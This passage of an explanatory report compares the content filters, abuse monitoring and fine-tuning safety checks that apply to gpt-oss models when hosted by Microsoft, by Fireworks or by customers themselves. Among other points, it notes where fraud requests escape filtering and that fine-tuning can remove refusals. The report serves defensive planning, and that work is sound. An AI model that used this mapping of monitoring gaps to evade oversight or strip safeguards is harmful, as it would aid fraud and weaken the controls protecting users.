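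Microsoft's default filter has no category for biological, chemical or cyber risks, although OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for all three. The violence category includes weapons and terrorism, so the filter may block a request that mentions an attack. But a question about a pathogen or a software flaw, written in neutral technical language, doesn't clearly belong in any category. The check for protected code detects code copied from public repositories, not malware.

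For this model, the filter's lack of coverage for everyday crime is probably more important. The model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold for severe harm, but it was weakest at refusing non-violent illicit requests, and the default filter has no category for those. If a user persuades the model to write a scam email, the text may contain no hate, sex, violence or self-harm for the filter to detect.

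Abuse monitoring could help here, since it enforces broader rules. Microsoft's code of conduct (copy of July 2025) prohibits any use that can "inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society", which would include fraud. But monitoring might miss a careful fraudster, who may produce neither of the signals Microsoft gives as examples, harmful content and repeated jailbreak attempts.

Microsoft has stronger protections for some models. In its Azure OpenAI transparency note (April 2026 copy), under "Avoid triggering mandatory safeguards", Microsoft says that Azure Direct Models "may have safeguards" against security exploits, including the output of biosecurity content and raw chain of thought. A customer who tries to get around them violates the Acceptable Use Policy and may face suspension. Microsoft does not list the models that have these safeguards, and here too it refers readers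 only to OpenAI's cards for models other than gpt-oss.

The safeguard against revealing raw chain of thought evidently doesn't apply to gpt-oss-120b. For other reasoning models, Microsoft provides summaries of the reasoning and warns that attempts to extract the original may lead to throttling or suspension. For gpt-oss-120b, Microsoft advertises "complete access to the model's reasoning process", and hesamzkr received the reasoning text. Hiding it would achieve little, because anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and read its reasoning.

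A biosecurity safeguard would make more sense. Microsoft could check gpt-oss-120b's answers for hazardous biology, as it could for any model it hosts, and this would protect applications whose users have no copy of the weights. But neither the catalog page nor the transparency note mentions such a check for gpt-oss-120b. A company whose chatbot might attract questions about pathogens should assume there is none and add its own, for example by running gpt-oss-safeguard with a written policy on biology.

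## What changes when customers run the weights themselves?

Customers who run gpt-oss themselves keep the refusals that OpenAI trained into the weights. They lose Microsoft's content filter and almost certainly its abuse monitoring, because Microsoft provides both through its hosting service. In return, they can keep prompts private, work offline and change the model as they like. There are also several options between Microsoft's hosting and a plain download, and Microsoft doesn't always say which protections these include.

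### Fireworks hosting

Fireworks AI runs gpt-oss on its own cloud, and customers reach it through Foundry. Microsoft (copy of May 2026) applies its default guardrail to these deployments unless the customer chooses another. Fireworks AI says in *Model security* (copy of August 2026) that it applies no guardrails itself by default, so a customer who goes to Fireworks directly has to add a filter.

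Microsoft's instructions for the Fireworks service don't mention abuse monitoring. Microsoft describes monitoring for models "designated and deployed" as Azure Direct Models, and the Fireworks versions are not among them. A customer therefore can't assume that anyone is looking for patterns of misuse.

Prompts sent this way leave Microsoft's systems. Microsoft excludes the service from its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe, and tells customers not to use it for payment card data. The service also lacks FedRAMP authorization, the US government's security approval for cloud products.

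Fireworks AI advertises that it holds prompts only in memory while it processes each request. This helps privacy but leaves Fireworks with no stored prompts to review for abuse. The company calls itself a "first-party provider inside Microsoft Foundry", whereas Microsoft calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product". A compliance team should go by Microsoft's terms.

### Managed compute and Azure Machine Learning

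Microsoft tells customers in *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* (copy of June 2026), "You manage the infrastructure for these managed compute resources." Azure's general privacy and security commitments still apply, and processing stays within one region.

When customers run the weights themselves, no filter is on by default. In a comparison of deployment options, Microsoft (copy of May 2026) describes filtering for managed compute as "Via Azure AI Content Safety APIs", so customers must write code to send text to the filter and act on the result. In another comparison from the same month, Microsoft answers "No". The two entries are compatible, but someone who read only the longer one could think that filtering was included.

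Microsoft doesn't say whether it monitors gpt-oss for abuse on managed compute. It describes the abuse monitoring for Azure Direct Models as part of its hosted service, so the monitoring probably doesn't extend to machines the customer manages. A customer might still expect it, because other Azure Direct Models come with it and Microsoft lists both gpt-oss models among those it sells on managed compute.

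Microsoft scans the containers (software packages) of models sold by Azure for vulnerabilities that could leak data. It doesn't scan every model in the catalog, and the scans don't check what a model writes.

Customers can also set up the machines through Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for training and running models. *Deploying GPT-OSS as Azure ML Online Endpoint* (maljazaery, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, explains how to do this with a script. The reader copies the script, chooses a machine, deploys the model and sends it the message "Hello!". No step adds a filter. Its monitoring section gives commands for listing endpoints and reading logs, which help find technical faults.

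maljazaery calls these endpoints "fully managed", but the management consists of tasks such as scaling, authentication and rolling out updates. In the post's load test, gpt-oss-20b on one H100, a data-center graphics processor, handled up to 3.1 requests per second. That is more than 11,000 answers an hour, and a customer who followed only these steps would filter none of them.

### Company servers, personal devices and downloads

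For companies with their own servers, Microsoft offers Foundry Local on Azure Local, which runs models on Kubernetes, software that manages applications across a group of machines. Microsoft mentions this option in its introduction to Foundry Local (copy of June 2026) but doesn't say there whether the option includes gpt-oss, a filter or monitoring.

The ordinary version of Foundry Local runs inside an application on the user's device. It needs no Azure subscription, and Microsoft says it processes prompts and outputs locally. The software uses the network to download models and components, and users who report a problem may choose to share logs. Microsoft describes no content filter for this version, and it can't monitor prompts because it doesn't receive them. The application's developer can't see them either, unless the application sends them to the developer.

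Customers who download the weights can run them anywhere. Microsoft tells them, "You're responsible for how data is processed when you use the model." Because that sentence is about data, a company could check its privacy obligations and still not realize that it had no output filter. Microsoft warns elsewhere that customers "run a higher risk of exposing users to harmful content" without filtering, but that warning is for serverless deployments, which normally come with a filter.

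The table compares the routes, with Microsoft's own hosting first. "Unstated" means that the documentation in the last column doesn't answer the question.

| Route | Who runs the model | Filter on by default | Abuse monitoring | Where prompts go | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by Azure | Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Microsoft's systems | Microsoft, data privacy, May 2026 |
| Fireworks | Fireworks AI | Yes, from Microsoft | Unstated | Microsoft and Fireworks AI | Microsoft, Fireworks setup, May 2026 |
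| Managed compute | Customer, on Azure machines | No | Unstated | Azure, in one region | Microsoft, catalog data privacy, June 2026; Microsoft, deployment options, May 2026 |
| Azure Machine Learning endpoint | Customer, on Azure machines | Unstated; no setup step adds one | Unstated | The customer's endpoint in Azure | maljazaery, September 2025 |
| Kubernetes (Foundry Local on Azure Local) | Customer, on its own servers | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Microsoft, Foundry Local, June 2026 |
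| Foundry Local | The user's device | Unstated; no filter described | Unstated, but Microsoft receives no prompts | They stay on the device | Microsoft, Foundry Local, June 2026 |
| Download | Customer | Unstated; the weights contain no separate filter | Unstated | Wherever the customer runs the model | Microsoft, catalog data privacy, June 2026 |

### What customers keep, lose and gain

An unmodified copy of gpt-oss should refuse mostly the same requests on a company server as it does in Azure. Fireworks AI's *Can safety filters or content restrictions be disabled on text generation models?* (copy of October 2025) describes trained-in safety features, which customers cannot switch off through a setting, as "core behaviors of the model, not external filters".

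Refusals are less certain in the PC versions because Microsoft compresses them further. Microsoft warns on the CPU version's page of "a slight difference in output from the base model". Compression probably leaves most refusals intact, but OpenAI tested the original weights, and Microsoft gives no refusal results for the compressed copy.

When customers run the weights themselves, Microsoft's filter and monitoring no longer apply, and Microsoft can't suspend access to the model. A well-meaning company loses a backup that might have caught its mistakes, though it can still close its own users' accounts. Someone who downloads the model to run scams no longer has to worry about losing access.

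Customers have good reasons to run the weights themselves. A law firm or hospital that runs the model on its own server doesn't have to ask Microsoft for an exemption from human review. A ship or a remote clinic can use a local model without an internet connection. Developers who use Foundry Local can also keep an application on a fixed version of a model.

Self-hosting also gives customers full control over the filter. For example, Microsoft's default filter may block the realistic conversations about self-harm that a helpline uses to train its counselors. The helpline needs approval to turn the filter off on the hosted service, but on its own server it could build one that allows those conversations and blocks everything else it doesn't want. Self-hosting can therefore be as safe as Microsoft's hosting, or safer for a particular use, but only if the customer builds suitable safeguards.

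### Checks on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's safety, and the loss is hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports experiments with 150 versions of two base models, fine-tuned on two datasets. The experiments predate gpt-oss, but they suggest that a company should repeat its safety tests after every round of training and not rely on a single result.

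Microsoft runs two checks when customers fine-tune certain models on its hosted service. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a 2025 copy, describes them:

- Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails.
- After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and looks for the same four harms in its answers. If the model produces too many harmful answers, the customer can't deploy it.

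Customers can't change the thresholds, and their own filter settings don't affect them. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", and doesn't charge for a training run that fails. Since the checks cover only four harms, a model trained to write convincing scam emails might pass both.

It is unclear whether these checks cover gpt-oss. The 2025 copy names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft's later transparency note refers to "advanced fine-tuned models" without listing them, and the company's data-privacy page describes safety evaluations for fine-tuned Azure Direct Models in general.

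Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* (copy of May 2026) lists only the smaller model as available for hosted fine-tuning. When Microsoft added that model, AliciaFrame (2025) promised in *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* that customers would have "the same experience" with open models as with OpenAI's. That might include the safety checks, but the post doesn't mention them.

Microsoft's use of the term "OpenAI models" is another reason to doubt that it checks fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b for safety. Its fine-tuning guide groups gpt-oss-20b with the "open-source models" and reserves some features for "OpenAI models", including pausing a job, which creates a deployable version "after safety evaluations are complete". In an overview from the same month, Microsoft says that fine-tuning on managed compute doesn't include OpenAI models, although it had offered gpt-oss-20b there since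 August 2025. Microsoft seems to use the term for OpenAI's closed models, so customers shouldn't count on a safety check for gpt-oss-20b until Microsoft confirms one.

On managed compute, customers fine-tune the model on machines they rent. NandiniMuralidharan (2025) explains in *Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b Now Available on Managed Compute* that the method updates only 1% of the parameters and can run on a single H100. The post covers every step from setup to deployment but doesn't mention a safety check. Fine-tuning is just as cheap for someone who wants to remove the model's refusals, and Microsoft cannot inspect weights that a customer changes on a private server.

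Customers can also bring changed weights back to Foundry by importing their own full version of gpt-oss-120b for Fireworks to host. Microsoft doesn't evaluate these versions either, so one with its refusals removed could run inside Foundry with Microsoft's default filter as its main safeguard.

### An example: moving a support chatbot

If the shop from the earlier example moves its customer-service chatbot from Microsoft's hosted gpt-oss-120b to its own server, the model will still refuse many harmful requests, and the shop can reuse its system message. But the shop would have to replace the harm classifiers, the jailbreak detector, the checks for protected text and code, and the abuse monitoring.

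The closest substitute for the filter is Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft also sells as a separate service. The shop's software would send each customer message to Azure for checking, pass acceptable messages to the model, and have Azure check each answer before displaying it. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* (copy of January 2026) lists the same four harm categories with adjustable thresholds, and detection of jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents, and protected text and code.

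Microsoft lets customers create categories from examples of what they want to block, so the shop could even add one for fraud, which the hosted default filter doesn't cover. But Microsoft charges for checking prompts and outputs, and every message still goes to Azure. Microsoft says in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* (copy of July 2024) that the data stays in the region the customer selects. That may satisfy a shop that moved to save money or to customize the model, but not one that moved to keep its customers' messages on its premises.

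Microsoft offers parts of Content Safety as containers that customers run on their own machines. Microsoft (copy of April 2026) lists containers for harmful text, harmful images and prompt attacks, but none for protected material or custom categories. The listed containers are still in preview.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to run the containers without an internet connection. In July 2025, Microsoft accepted applications only from customers who work directly with its account teams, so a small business without an account team would probably not qualify. Customers could use the containers only for the purpose they had registered. Approved customers buy a commitment plan. Microsoft offers no service-level agreement for offline containers, according to a June 2026 copy of its page.

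The shop could use gpt-oss-safeguard instead, because anyone can download those models. The shop writes a policy in ordinary language, for example that the chatbot must not help customers make false refund claims. For each message or answer, the safeguard model reads the policy and the text, reasons about them and returns a label. The shop's software then decides whether to block the text. To change the rules, the shop edits the policy and doesn't need to train a new classifier.

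This approach needs more hardware. On its page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI says that the larger version fits on one H100, so the shop might need a second expensive processor just to run the checks. OpenAI recommends the 20b version for faster responses, and users can also lower the reasoning effort. Even so, customers would wait longer because the shop would be running a reasoning model before and after every answer.

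The safeguard models read only text, and OpenAI says that their raw reasoning isn't meant for general users. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) gives safety scores for the models as chatbots, which is not their intended use, and its test in several languages doesn't directly measure how well they apply a policy, so the shop would have to test them on its own conversations. Because OpenAI built them from gpt-oss, a prompt that fools the chatbot may fool the safeguard model too.

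Microsoft lists the smaller version, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, in its Foundry catalog. On the model's page (copy of September 2026), still marked as a preview, Microsoft suggests using the model to filter inputs and outputs. The shop still has to write the policy and connect the model to its chatbot.

Whichever filter it chooses, the shop must also write the code that handles a failed check and hides the chain of thought from customers.

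A filter alone doesn't replace abuse monitoring. The shop would also have to record which accounts trigger the filter, look for repeated attempts, have someone review the serious cases and close accounts when necessary. gpt-oss-safeguard could help by labeling saved conversations in batches overnight, when delay doesn't matter. But the shop would then have to store customers' messages and let staff read some of them, so it should tell customers so and delete the records once it no longer needs them.
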